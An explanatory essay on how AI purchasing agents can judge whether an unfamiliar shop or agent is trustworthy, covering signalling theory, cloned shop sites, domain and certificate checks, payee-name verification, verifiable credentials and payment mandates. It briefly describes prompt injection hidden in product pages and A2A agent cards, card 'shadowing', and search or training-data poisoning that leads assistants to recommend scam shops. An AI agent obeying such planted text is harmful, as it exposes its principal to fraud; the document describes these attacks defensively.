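# How AI agents should judge whether a counterparty can be trusted when reputation is cheap to fake

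## What the agent has to judge, and why the usual signs fail

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and observing the result. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Many of its tasks involve an outside party, the counterparty, which may be a shop, a firm, a worker, a website or another agent. The agent might order a replacement part from an online shop, download a printer driver from a site it has never visited, or hire a freelance translator, or another company's translation agent, to put a contract into Spanish. It has to decide whether to rely on a stranger, and the principal bears the loss if it decides badly.

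Companies are still cautious in how they deploy agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, found two dominant patterns among a selection of firms: internal agents whose output a person or a program can check, and outward-facing agents with narrow duties and strict guardrails. Consumers have gone further, using open-ended agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes that pursue whatever their users ask. These agents have begun to appear as customers of businesses' services.

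Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular espresso machine for under $450. The agent finds it for $440 at a retailer the user knows and, through an advertisement, for $400 at a shop neither of them has heard of. The unfamiliar shop would save the user $40, but if it takes the money and sends nothing, the user loses $400. That $400 is the exposure, the most the principal (here, the user) can lose if the counterparty cheats.

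### Identity, intent and ability

To decide whether it can trust a shop, the agent has to answer three questions: is the shop the business it claims to be, does it intend to send the machine, and is it able to? The first is about authenticity, which applies to documents as well as parties. The other two are about trustworthiness, which is whether a correctly identified party will and can do what it promises. The World Economic Forum's *Trust is the new currency in the AI agent economy* (2025) also bases trust on competence and intent.

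The sociologist James Coleman retold an episode at the London merchant bank Hambros. A prominent Norwegian ship owner telephoned to say that he needed £200,000 within half an hour, or a repaired ship would stay stuck in Amsterdam. The manager telexed the Amsterdam branch to pay while the caller was still on the line. A trainee who had watched this asked how the manager could be sure whose voice it was, and how he knew the man could be relied on to repay. The manager needed an answer to both questions. A familiar voice or some private way of identifying himself would help show that the caller was the ship owner, but would be little help in judging whether he would repay. For that, the manager needed different evidence, such as long dealings and a business relationship that the owner would not want to spoil.

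A seller can steal even when there is good evidence of its identity. Suppose the espresso shop is a properly registered company. Its web certificate matches its domain, the company register lists a real director at a real address, and for two years it delivered what it sold. Then sales collapse and the director decides to close. In its last three weeks the shop advertises the machine at $400, takes 200 orders, ships none of them and goes into liquidation with $80,000 missing. The shop would have correctly passed every identity check. If instead the director had meant to deliver but the importer had gone bankrupt, the buyers would have lost just as much, but through a failure of ability.

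*Tempting the Agent*, an economic model from 2026, helps explain the timing. In it, a party with a good reputation weighs what it could grab now against the business its reputation would bring later. That later business is worth nothing to a firm about to close. Hu and Rong make the general point in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (2025): "Verifiable identity is not the same as trustworthiness". They still treat verifiable identity as a prerequisite, because without it there is nobody to pursue afterwards.

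### Hidden quality and the price of a signal

An agent cannot observe a seller's intent or ability directly. It sees a web page, and the seller knows much more than the page shows. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what this does to a market. In a simple version, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars below $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so the buyer would overpay. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars won't sell either, and the rest are worth an average of about $560 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

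Buyers deal with this problem by relying on signals. A signal is anything observable that an agent takes as evidence of authenticity or trustworthiness, such as a rating, a certificate, a warranty or a well-made website. Social Science Bites (2021) credits Michael Spence with a central part in formalising the theory. He asked how an employer can tell whether an applicant is likely to be productive. A qualification can show this if productive people find it easier to earn, and if it is difficult enough to deter the others but not so difficult that it deters productive people too. If it were equally hard for everyone and brought everyone the same reward, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

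Online shopping is a harder case than the job market, because the cheat gains more from being believed than the honest seller does. Some invented figures show how much more. Suppose that looking reputable brings a shop 50 orders at $400. An honest shop keeps a margin of perhaps $60 on each, or $3,000 in all, while a shop that ships nothing keeps the full $20,000. No signal that costs both of them the same can separate them, since the fraud can outspend the honest shop on anything. A deposit of $25,000 that the shop forfeits if it fails to deliver is different. It costs the honest shop the use of the money for a year, about $1,250 at 5 per cent, and it costs the fraud more than it stole. (This assumes that somebody reliably detects the fraud and collects the deposit, which is a large assumption.)

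The agent should therefore compare the forging cost, which is what a dishonest party must spend to produce a signal it has not earned, with the total the forger can take from all its victims by using that signal. A $300 website looks like a poor investment for stealing one espresso machine but an excellent one for stealing fifty. How far a signal should move the agent's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is from an honest party than from a dishonest one.

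### The secondary problem of trust

An agent that relies on signs of trustworthiness must also judge whether to believe them, because an opportunist has every reason to display whatever signs people look for. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta called this the "secondary problem of trust", as distinct from the primary problem of whether a person will do some particular thing. Cook writes in *Trust in Society* (2001), which contains their chapter, that they consider the secondary problem the central one.

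Gambetta and Hamill's *Streetwise* (2005) applied the idea to taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who had to decide in moments whether a stranger was a genuine passenger or someone posing as one to dodge the fare, rob the driver or kill him. They interviewed 45 drivers and dispatchers in Belfast and 63 drivers in New York, rode in many taxis, and in Belfast also talked to ten fare-dodgers and three robbers. They described the driver's choice as a game with illustrative payoffs: 3 for carrying a genuine passenger, 0 for driving on, and −3 for picking up a villain. The choice is easy if the driver knows which type is at the kerb, but he has to infer this from signs. A sign separates the types perfectly only if showing it is worthwhile for a genuine passenger but not for a villain, given what the villain stands to gain.

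A smile is worthless by this test. According to Möllering's (2006) review of the book, drivers favoured older passengers over younger ones, women over men, people who phoned over people who hailed, and known faces over strangers. A combination of such signs was much more reliable than any one alone. Some signs were very local. In Belfast, for example, drivers were suspicious of a sober passenger on a Saturday night. Drivers who were still unsure could probe, for example by asking about things that only a genuine customer from the area would be likely to know.

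Drivers also favoured white passengers over black ones, which shows that this kind of screening harms honest people who have features that drivers distrust. These passengers have to find some extra way to reassure the driver, or go without a ride. A driver who never stops for them never learns that he misjudged them. A new and honest espresso shop with no record is in a similar position, and an agent that refuses every unknown seller will never get the evidence that some of them could be trusted.

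Gambetta and Hamill concede that their interviews could not control the variables, which limits the study as a test of the theory. Möllering has a more basic objection. He argues that the signs sorted people only imperfectly, that drivers often spoke of gut feeling, and that the study should explain how they managed to trust anyway. He regards screening and probing as risk management, and thinks trust begins where prediction ends. He may well be right about taxi drivers, but for an agent spending somebody else's money, risk management seems to be most of the job, and there is little reason to take a leap of faith.

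### What has become cheap

Many of the drivers' best signs were by-products. A middle-aged woman looks like one without effort, and a young robber can hardly imitate her. The web used to offer similar by-products. A shop with a stockroom could easily photograph it, while a fraud had to find one first. A business with enough customers could collect two hundred differently worded reviews without effort, but somebody had to write them for a business with no customers. Fluent product descriptions, staff portraits, a plausible invoice and a person answering questions at midnight all worked in roughly this way.

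Generative AI has removed most of that difference. Models can cheaply produce text, photographs, documents, voices, faces and customer-service conversations. The trainee at Hambros worried about an imitated voice on the telephone, and the World Economic Forum now notes that a familiar face on a video call could be an AI-generated avatar. Some evidence is still expensive to produce. Hu and Rong write that "a prompt cannot conjure a valid third-party credential", and nobody can generate five years of actual trading or money on deposit.

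Content that is easy to generate is a bigger problem when identities are also easy to create, because one party can secretly control many of them (Sybil identities). A single operator can run the espresso shop, the 300 customers who praise it, and the comparison site that ranks it first. Taxi drivers could rely on clusters of signs because each additional sign made imitation harder. When one operator generates all the signs, their agreement is very weak evidence of trustworthiness.

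Agents themselves have two further weaknesses. The first is that they often run as many instances of one design. Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw then repeats across the whole population, so a forgery that gets past one instance may get past thousands, whereas a robber who had learned to fool one driver still had to fool the next, who might look for something else. The second is that the material an agent inspects can influence its behavior. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a product page. A shop's page might thus supply both false evidence and an instruction to stop checking.

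### Six bases of trust

If the agent can't rely much on appearance, it needs another basis for trust. Hu and Rong compared the protocols that companies and developers have proposed for dealings between agents, and sorted what those protocols rely on into six bases. The table applies each basis to the espresso machine.

| Basis | What the agent relies on | How it fails | In the espresso purchase |
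|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from an outside issuer | The issuer is careless, or revokes too late | A dealer certificate signed by the manufacturer |
| Claim | The party's description of itself | Nobody has checked it | "Authorised dealer, in stock" on the product page |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of an action or a state | It covers only what somebody can specify and verify | A courier's signed delivery receipt |
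| Stake | Money the party forfeits if found to have cheated | Nobody detects the cheating, or the theft exceeds the deposit | A bond lodged with a marketplace |
| Reputation | Feedback on past dealings | Fake raters, fresh identities, a long honest run before one big theft | The shop's star rating |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the party can do | The limits leak, or hamper honest dealings | A card number that works once, for at most $400 |

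These serve different purposes. A brief mostly establishes identity or eligibility. A reputation is evidence of intent and ability, as long as the ratings come from real customers and the shop cannot reopen under another name. Stake changes the counterparty's incentives. Hu and Rong describe constraint as a substitute for trust more than a measure of it. Even proof can be incomplete. The courier's receipt can show that a parcel reached the right address without showing that it contained an espresso machine.

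The protocols combine these bases differently. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has each agent publish a card describing its own skills, which is a claim, and leaves most vetting to whoever deploys it. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries for agents' identities, feedback and validation. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that early adopters have registered many agents but used them little. Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis suffices. They would require proof and stake for actions that could do serious harm, use briefs to establish identity, and let reputation influence which candidates an agent prefers but never justify waiving a safeguard. They base this recommendation on an analysis of designs and did not measure how much fraud each basis prevents.

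### What the setting already protects

How much of this an agent needs depends on where it is dealing. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that binds both sides:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Trust rests on provenance: the organisation knows where each agent came from and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and use shared infrastructure. Trust is mediated, since the framework stands between parties that do not control each other.
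- In an open environment no central authority binds the parties. The default between strangers is distrust, and trust is either verified or absent.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the work, says organisations in open environments can either trust nobody and lock their agents down, or adopt voluntary standards. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an attempt at such a standard, aims to let agents deal with each other "without pre-existing trust". Security is meant to be proportional to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to getting a medical diagnosis.

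So before it examines the espresso shop, the agent should ask what protection is already in place. If the shop sold through a marketplace that vets its sellers and holds the $400 until the machine arrives, a fake stockroom photograph would hardly matter, because the shop would not be paid if it sent nothing. The same shop selling at the same price on its own website is in the open environment. The payment method may still provide some shared governance if a card issuer reverses disputed charges, but an irreversible transfer provides none. The advertisement adds nothing, because it shows only that somebody paid for a placement, and a fraud that keeps $400 from every order can afford one.

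## Establishing who the counterparty is

The unfamiliar espresso shop sells from its own website, so the agent first has to find out who runs it. A fraudster can copy a real firm's name, logo, address and company number onto a site in minutes, but taking over the firm's own domain, telephone line or bank account is much harder. The most useful identity checks therefore test whether the site's operator controls something that belongs to the firm. The agent can run these checks roughly in order of time and expense, starting with those that take a fraction of a second.

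### The scale of imitation

McCarty Carino (2026), a reporter for the American radio programme Marketplace, nearly bought a hair product from a cloned shop. The top result of a Google search for the Italian brand Davines was a sponsored link to an "Official Online Shop". The pages had no misspellings or clumsy graphics. Only the address, davineas.com, showed that the site was fake, and the reporter noticed it half a second before pressing the buy button.

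The same report cites the security firm Netcraft, which said in 2025 that it had identified 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands. The count is rough because Netcraft recognises AI-generated sites by leftovers in the code, such as to-do lists and emojis, so it probably misses the tidier ones. Netcraft also sells a service for getting such sites removed.

Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* describes one AI site-building platform that received fewer than 250 abuse reports in January 2025 and more than 4,000 a month by October. On another, attacks rose from about 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. Some platforms require only an email address to sign up. Most filter out requests for fake pages, but Netcraft's testers easily generated working clones of a postal service and a streaming service. Malwarebytes' *Criminals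 are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) describes a copy of the security firm's own site that criminals made with an AI tool from Vercel, a web-hosting company.

### Fake shops in AI assistants' answers

A search tool may send an agent that wants to buy something to a clone of a retailer's site. Ask Silver, a British scam-checking service, asked ChatGPT for popular bags from the footwear retailer Russell & Bromley. The answer listed products, prices and sources, and some source links led to copies of the retailer's site offering up to 80 per cent off, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). Ask Silver also found clones of the homeware chain Dunelm's site. OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index.

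National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* reports that these sites take payment for goods that never arrive, and that AI recommendations send them hundreds of visitors a day. In *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, the AI editor of Tom's Guide describes ordering a swimsuit and shorts from a clone that ChatGPT had recommended. OpenAI replied that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

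National Trading Standards, a British consumer-protection body, blames "poisoning", in which criminals plant documents in the data that developers use to train a model. It cites research showing that a small number of documents can be enough, but offers no evidence that anyone did this for the fake shops. OpenAI's remedy suggests that the shops reached the model by a simpler route, through search, because removing a site from a search index would do little about something a model had learned in training.

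That route runs through ordinary search, and it can make a week-old shop look established:

1. The operator publishes the clone, then plants mentions of it on older websites. Netcraft found a cryptocurrency scam whose operators abused compromised WordPress plugins to post fake comments, with links, on well-known sites. Netcraft's *AI-Powered Phishing, Quishing and Scalable Spoofing* describes Hacklink, a marketplace that sells access to thousands of hacked websites for the same purpose.
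2. Search engines treat links from established sites as a sign of importance, so the clone rises in the rankings.
3. The assistant turns the user's question into search queries, fetches some of the top results and writes an answer from them. If four of the fetched pages mention the shop, the model may take this as agreement between four sources, although one person wrote all four mentions.

Nobody has shown that the Russell & Bromley clones rose in this way, and the documented campaigns mostly target bank and cryptocurrency customers, but the technique would work just as well for shops. It also undermines the common advice, which Tom's Guide repeats, to look for mentions of a shop on forums and other third-party sites. An agent that follows this advice should ignore any mention that a stranger could have posted, and count several mentions as one if they share wording or appeared in the same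 week.

Models also give wrong web addresses when no criminal has manipulated them. Netcraft asked models in ordinary language for the websites of 50 brands, and the brands did not control 34 per cent of the 131 hostnames the models gave. An agent should therefore never rely on a model's memory for a firm's web address.

### Domain names and certificates

The easiest check is to compare the site's domain, character by character, with the domain of the firm it claims to be. Ordinary code should do this, because a language model can overlook an extra letter. The code has to compare the registered part of the address. In davines.com.shop-pay.example, that part is shop-pay.example, and its owner can put anything in front of it. The comparison also detects letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones, which a person would miss.

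If a site's domain exactly matches the firm's correct domain, the agent has reached the right firm's site, unless somebody has hacked it. A near match is a strong warning. *Study finds 28,000 fake domains mimic top websites* (Williams, 2026) reports that third parties had registered 28,212 lookalikes of 20 heavily visited sites. The agent must get the correct domain from somewhere other than the site or the advertisement, which may not be possible for a shop that nobody has heard of.

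The agent can next check the site's TLS certificate, the file that lets a browser encrypt its connection and confirm that it has reached the domain in the address bar. To get one, an applicant typically proves control of the domain by placing a code on the site or in the domain's records. The process is automatic, often free, and takes minutes, so a clone of a real shop can get a certificate too. A valid certificate can rule out an intercepted connection and show that the agent has reached whoever controls davineas.com, but not that this person is honest or has any connection to Davines. Some certificates also name a company whose registration the issuer has checked, but many honest shops don't have that kind.

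### Domain age and blocklists

Registration records show when a domain was registered. Certificate transparency logs, which are public, append-only lists of issued certificates, show when the domain's certificates were issued. If a domain dates from 2014 but its first certificate in years is three weeks old, somebody may have bought a lapsed domain to make a new site look established. The logs can also reveal an operator's other sites when one certificate covers several domains, such as a dozen misspelt brand names.

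A recently registered domain is a reasonable warning sign because operators discard domains quickly. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) reports that the .bond ending had 1.13 million new registrations in a zone of 1.15 million domains. A fraudster can get around an age check by waiting, buying an old domain or hacking an established site. They can also use the free subdomain that many AI site builders supply, and a careless lookup will then return the builder's domain age and certificate.

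An agent can also consult a blocklist of known malicious sites, but these lists miss many sites and add others late. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured how long phishing domains, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords or card details, went undetected. The median was 16.3 days after registration for domains that criminals had registered themselves, and 86 days for legitimate domains that they had hijacked. The median also varied by target, from 1.4 days for imitations of the US Postal Service to 440 days for imitations of Microsoft.

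*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested the best-known list, Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use. Over five months, the researchers took 286,237 phishing addresses from an industry feed, revisited each one every 30 minutes until it went offline, and checked whether Google had listed it. Safe Browsing listed 18.4 per cent. Half the sites were offline within about five and a half hours, while Google took a median of 5.8 hours and an average of 4.5 days to list the ones it caught. Addresses that redirected to another page were about eight times less likely to be listed.

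Lee and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of sites were down before Google listed them. In one passage this is the share of listings that came too late, but in another it seems to be the share of sites that were down by the average listing time of 109 hours. If the figure is based on the average, it exaggerates the delay, because half of the listings came within six hours.

Two other things limit how far the study applies to shopping agents. The researchers used the downloadable version of Google's list, but Google also offers real-time checks, which it expected to block 25 per cent more phishing attempts, according to KnowBe4's *The Average Malicious Website Exists for Less Than 10 Minutes*. That increase would raise the 18.4 per cent figure to only 23 per cent. The sample also consisted of phishing pages, and a fake shop may stay up longer because it has to collect orders, giving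 a blocklist more time to find it.

Still, the agent should learn very little from a clean Safe Browsing result. Safe Browsing leaves 81.6 per cent of phishing sites unlisted, so even if it never lists an honest shop, a clean result is only about 1.2 times as likely for an honest shop as for a phishing site. But if the shop is listed, the agent should stop.

### Company registers and independent contact

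A company register entry shows that a legal entity exists, when it was formed, whether it is still active and, in many countries, who its directors are. It usually doesn't show which website belongs to the company. A website impersonating a real firm can therefore display that firm's registration number, and an agent that looks it up will find a valid entry. A fraudster with slightly more money can register a new company or buy a dormant one that is several years old.

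Entries can also lag behind events. Russell & Bromley's original company went into administration in January 2026, and the fashion retailer Next bought the brand. An agent checking the old company would have found an insolvent firm behind a brand that was still trading. Ask Silver suspects the cloners were exploiting this confusion.

The agent needs to link the register entry to the website, and the best way is to ask the firm. The agent finds a telephone number or address in a source that the site's operator could not have written, then asks whether the domain and the bank account belong to the firm. That source might be the espresso machine manufacturer's list of dealers or an old invoice of the user's. Danske Bank's *Verification of Payee (VoP)* similarly advises customers whose payment details don't match to call a trusted number and avoid any number that arrived in an email or text message.

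Calling the firm on an independently sourced number takes more work than a lookup because someone has to answer. It is also the hardest check for a clone to pass, because the question goes to the firm it is imitating. The check fails if the number came from a planted web page, and a small firm's number may be listed only on its own site.

### Matching the payee's name to the account

Until recently, banks in much of Europe sent a transfer to whatever account number the payer typed, whether or not the name matched. The European Union's instant payments regulation of 2024 changed this. Its Verification of Payee service works as follows:

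1. The payer enters the payee's name and account number (IBAN).
2. Before offering the payer the chance to authorise the transfer, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the two belong together.
3. The payee's bank compares the name with its records and returns one of four results, which Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists as match, close match, no match and verification not possible.
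4. After a close match, the payer's bank shows the name that really belongs to the account. After no match, it warns that the money may go to somebody other than the intended payee.
5. The payer decides, and may go ahead despite a warning.

The check is free and covers both ordinary and instant transfers in euro. Banks in the euro area have had to offer it since 9 October 2025, and those in other member states must do so by 9 July 2027. A bank that skips the check must refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result, but a bank that performed it properly is not liable for a wrong account number, so a payer who ignores a warning may have no claim. By April 2026, 2,768 banks and other payment providers had joined the scheme that carries the requests, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026).

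The bank must offer the check whichever channel the payer uses, but a business that submits payments in batches may opt out, and its purchasing agent would then see no warnings. A warning also does not block the payment, so the agent needs its own rule for when to stop.

The United Kingdom's older service, Confirmation of Payee, works in much the same way, using a name, sort code and account number. It covers Faster Payments, which handles everyday transfers, and CHAPS, which handles large ones. Banks must run the check at least whenever a customer enters a new payee. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) reports that the service covers over 99 per cent of the providers that send Faster Payments and that more than two million checks are made a day.

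That direction was due to expire on 1 November 2026. In July the regulator proposed removing the expiry date in a draft amendment called Direction 17a. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Our decisions, specific directions and requirements* lists a Direction 17a that varies Direction 17, which suggests an amendment went ahead, though the list does not include its terms. The regulator expected most providers to keep offering the check even without the rule.

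The American buyer of an espresso machine has no equivalent of Europe's payee checks. PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) describes such checks as still "built country by country". The European checks also do not cover card payments.

Some evidence suggests that name checks work. Pay.UK, which runs the British service, found that claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59 per cent since the service launched, and that losses from some types of fraud have fallen by 20 to 40 per cent. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the falls. The regulator also quotes an estimate that a payment is 25 times more likely to be fraudulent if the name doesn't match. Even so, most mismatches could be innocent. If one matching payment in 10,000 were fraudulent (an invented figure), only one mismatched payment in 400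 would be.

Honest sellers can fail the name check in several ways. Holvi, which provides accounts for small businesses, tells German sole traders that their account is usually in their personal name, not their brand name. Companies may use a commercial name as well as a legal one, but DZ Bank's *DZB Criteria for the Commercial Name VOP* notes that Germany has no uniform definition of a commercial name. If a payment firm collects the money, the account is in that firm's name. Lemonway's *Verify the name. Protect the payment!* tells payers to enter "Lemonway" as the beneficiary for every transfer. A match then identifies only Lemonway, so a clone of the shop that collected money through such a firm would also pass.

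### The espresso shop, genuine and cloned

Suppose the $400 offer comes from Alder Coffee Ltd, a firm invented for this example that has sold machines from aldercoffee.example for three years. Or suppose the advertisement leads to aldercoffee-sale.example, a copy somebody put up twelve days ago with the same photographs, company number and price. So that the name check applies, assume the user banks in the euro area and the shop wants a transfer worth $400. The last column of the table covers an honest firm that opened twelve days ago under its own name.

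| Check | Genuine firm | Clone | Honest new firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain against an independent listing | Same | Different | No listing yet |
| TLS certificate | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Domain age | Three years | Twelve days | Twelve days |
| Blocklist | Not listed | Probably not listed | Not listed |
| Company register | Active, accounts filed | The genuine firm's entry | Active, no accounts yet |
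| Independent contact | Firm confirms the site | Firm disowns the site | No independent number |
| Payee name | Match | No match | Match, or the owner's personal name |

The domain comparison, the independent call and the payee check are the most useful for telling the genuine firm from its clone, because each compares the site with something that Alder Coffee controls. The certificate, the blocklist and the register entry do not distinguish the two. Domain age does, but it would also reject an honest newcomer. The agent should compare domains first, since this takes almost no effort once it has found the manufacturer's dealer list. If the list gives a different domain, the agent can stop there or call Alder Coffee to ask whether both sites are theirs.

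Most of the newcomer's results are missing, while the clone's results contradict its claims. An agent that scores both as "failed" will turn away every new business. A contradiction should normally end the purchase unless the firm itself can explain it. If results are missing, the agent has learned little either way and needs other evidence.

A patient fraudster can match every entry in the newcomer's column by inventing a name, registering a company and opening an account in that company's name. The company impersonates no one, so no real firm can disown it. Its identity checks all give true results, as they did for the director who took 200 orders before closing down. With this kind of seller, the agent needs someone else to vouch for the firm, for instance through a signed business credential, or a way to pay that doesn't risk the whole $400.

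## Checking credentials of firms and agents

The espresso machine's manufacturer could vouch for an unfamiliar shop. An "authorised dealer" logo on the shop's page doesn't help, since anyone can copy a picture. A verifiable credential is harder to fake. An issuer digitally signs a statement about a subject, and anyone can check it.

### Issuers, holders and verifiers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes the main standard for these credentials. Version 2.0 became final in May 2025 as one of seven related specifications, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a late draft of that standard, defines the main roles. An issuer makes and signs claims about a subject, a holder keeps the credential and presents it, and a verifier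 checks it before relying on it.

In the espresso purchase, the manufacturer could issue a credential stating that Alder Coffee Ltd is an authorised dealer until 30 June 2027. Alder Coffee would hold the credential, and the buyer's agent would verify it. Alder Coffee would also be the credential's subject, but the holder and subject can differ, as when a parent holds a child's credential.

The manufacturer signs the credential with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes a single character of the credential, the check fails.

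To check a signature, the agent has to find the signer's public key. It can sometimes do this through a decentralised identifier (DID), such as did:example:123456abcdef, which its owner can usually create without asking a central authority. Software looks up the DID and retrieves a short document listing the owner's public keys. A DID alone doesn't show who owns it, and a fraudster can create thousands. It becomes evidence of the owner's identity when a trusted issuer names it in a credential, or when the owner publishes it on a domain the agent has already checked.

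### Verifying a dealer credential

If the shop sends the agent its dealer credential, ordinary code should check it and pass only the results to the language model, because the model might misread a key or accept a persuasive excuse for an expired date.

1. Check the signature against the issuer's public key. Without this check, anybody could write a credential from scratch or change the name on a real one.
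2. Check the issuer's authority. A fraudster can invent an "International Espresso Dealers' Council" and sign perfectly valid credentials in its name. The agent should get the manufacturer's key from the manufacturer's own domain or from a trust list, which is a published list of the certificate issuers that a checker should accept. Authority also has limits: the manufacturer knows who its dealers are, but probably not whether they are solvent.
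3. Check that the subject is the party in this deal, by company number, domain or DID. An agent that skips this may accept one firm's credential as evidence about another, such as a solvent parent company's credential from an insolvent subsidiary.
4. Make the presenter prove that it holds the subject's private key. The agent sends a random number that it has never used before, and the shop signs it together with the name of the site the agent is visiting. Otherwise a clone could present a copy of Alder Coffee's credential. If the signed reply left out the site's name, the clone could also forward the random number to the real Alder Coffee and pass the answer back.
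5. Check the dates. A shop that lost its dealership last year still has the old file.
6. Check whether the issuer has revoked the credential early, perhaps because the shop stopped paying its bills or somebody stole its key. A thief with that key would pass all the other checks.

If an agent asks an issuer whether a shop's credential has been revoked, the issuer learns which shop the agent's user is considering. One W3C specification avoids this with a long published string of bits, one for each credential. The agent downloads the whole string and checks the bit for that shop's credential. If it can't get the string, it should treat the credential as unverified, since an attacker may be blocking the download.

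After all six checks, the agent knows that the manufacturer made this statement about this shop and has not withdrawn it, but the manufacturer may still have been careless or wrong. Sporny and colleagues write, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." They leave each verifier to decide which issuers it trusts for which claims. Most of the agent's work is therefore judging the issuer, which it cannot do by calculation.

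### Credentials for firms

Many companies already have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code used mainly in financial markets. LEIs are public, so anyone can quote a company's code, and doing so doesn't prove who they are. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds a signed credential. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the system, authorises a small number of issuers to check firms and give them these credentials. A firm can then issue credentials to its own officers and staff. An agent that trusts the foundation's key can follow the signatures from the foundation to the issuer, then to the firm, and then to the person who signed the contract. The vLEI is in use, though a small espresso shop is unlikely to have one. It also has its own format, which software built for W3C credentials may not read.

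The European Union's qualified website authentication certificates are TLS certificates that also contain a verified legal identity. National authorities supervise the issuers, and each member state publishes a trust list of them. Payment firms already use these certificates to identify themselves to banks. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise them and show users the identity they contain. This is probably the most convenient credential for a shop that sells on its own website, because the agent receives it when it connects. But most honest shops use an ordinary free certificate, so an agent should infer little from the absence of a qualified one.

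The European Commission proposed European Business Wallets in November 2025. A firm would use one to store and present official documents, such as its registration or a power of attorney, anywhere in the EU. An agent should not expect a small business, such as an espresso shop, to have one yet.

### Credentials for agents

When the counterparty is an agent, such as another company's translation agent, the buyer's agent needs to know who is responsible for it. Under the A2A protocol, an agent's card lists its skills and the address where others should send it work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks on these cards. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so the work goes to the attacker. In context poisoning, an attacker puts a prompt injection in the card's descriptions.

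A2A cards can now carry a signature. The signer puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, then signs that text and attaches the signature. The client puts the card into the same form, so that both sides work from identical text, and checks the signature against it. This detects an altered card as long as the client knows whose key to expect. The signature can include a web address for the key, so an attacker can sign a fake card and point to a key on their own site. The client must therefore check that the key belongs to the organisation it meant to hire. Ghumare also notes that signing protects the card's integrity, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

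Signing is optional, and in AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, developers have to turn on both signing and verification. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says that clients should verify signatures where they exist, but also need their own policy on which issuers to accept and what to do after a revocation.

A more complete scheme would use a chain of credentials to tie the agent to someone who can be held responsible for it. The translation company would first prove its own legal identity, for instance with a vLEI. It would then sign a statement that a particular key belongs to its agent and that the agent may accept contracts worth up to, say, €5,000 until the end of March. The agent would prove that it holds the key. If the translation was bad, the client would know which company to pursue, and the company could hardly deny having authorised the agent. The client would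 still not know which model was running, and the company could replace it the next day without changing the key.

*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft for internet engineers, proposes verifiable agent cards that reveal only selected details to each client. No such scheme has become the common standard. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

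### Payment mandates

Payment systems have gone further in tying an agent to its user, because a shop that charges a card needs to know that the cardholder agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this agreement in signed credentials called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that the user approves on the spot and purchases that the agent makes alone. If the user left the agent to buy the espresso machine, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

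1. On a screen that no language model controls, the user approves and signs a set of limits, such as one machine of this model for at most $450. These "open" mandates include the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The shop signs a checkout stating the item and the $400 price.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for the order and the payment. Each contains a cryptographic hash of the checkout, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the price or the item.
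4. The payment provider compares the payment mandate with the user's limits before it releases a way to pay. The shop compares the order with the limits too.
5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2 requires ordinary code to do all the validation, even if a party uses a language model for other tasks. A shop can rely on a trust list of agent providers instead of a signature from the user.

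If the shop signs an offer of $400 and then charges $450, the user has proof of the offer. If the shop ships nothing, the same records show that the user authorised the payment, so the user would have to claim non-delivery and could not plausibly call the charge unauthorised. AP2 does not specify how to resolve such a dispute.

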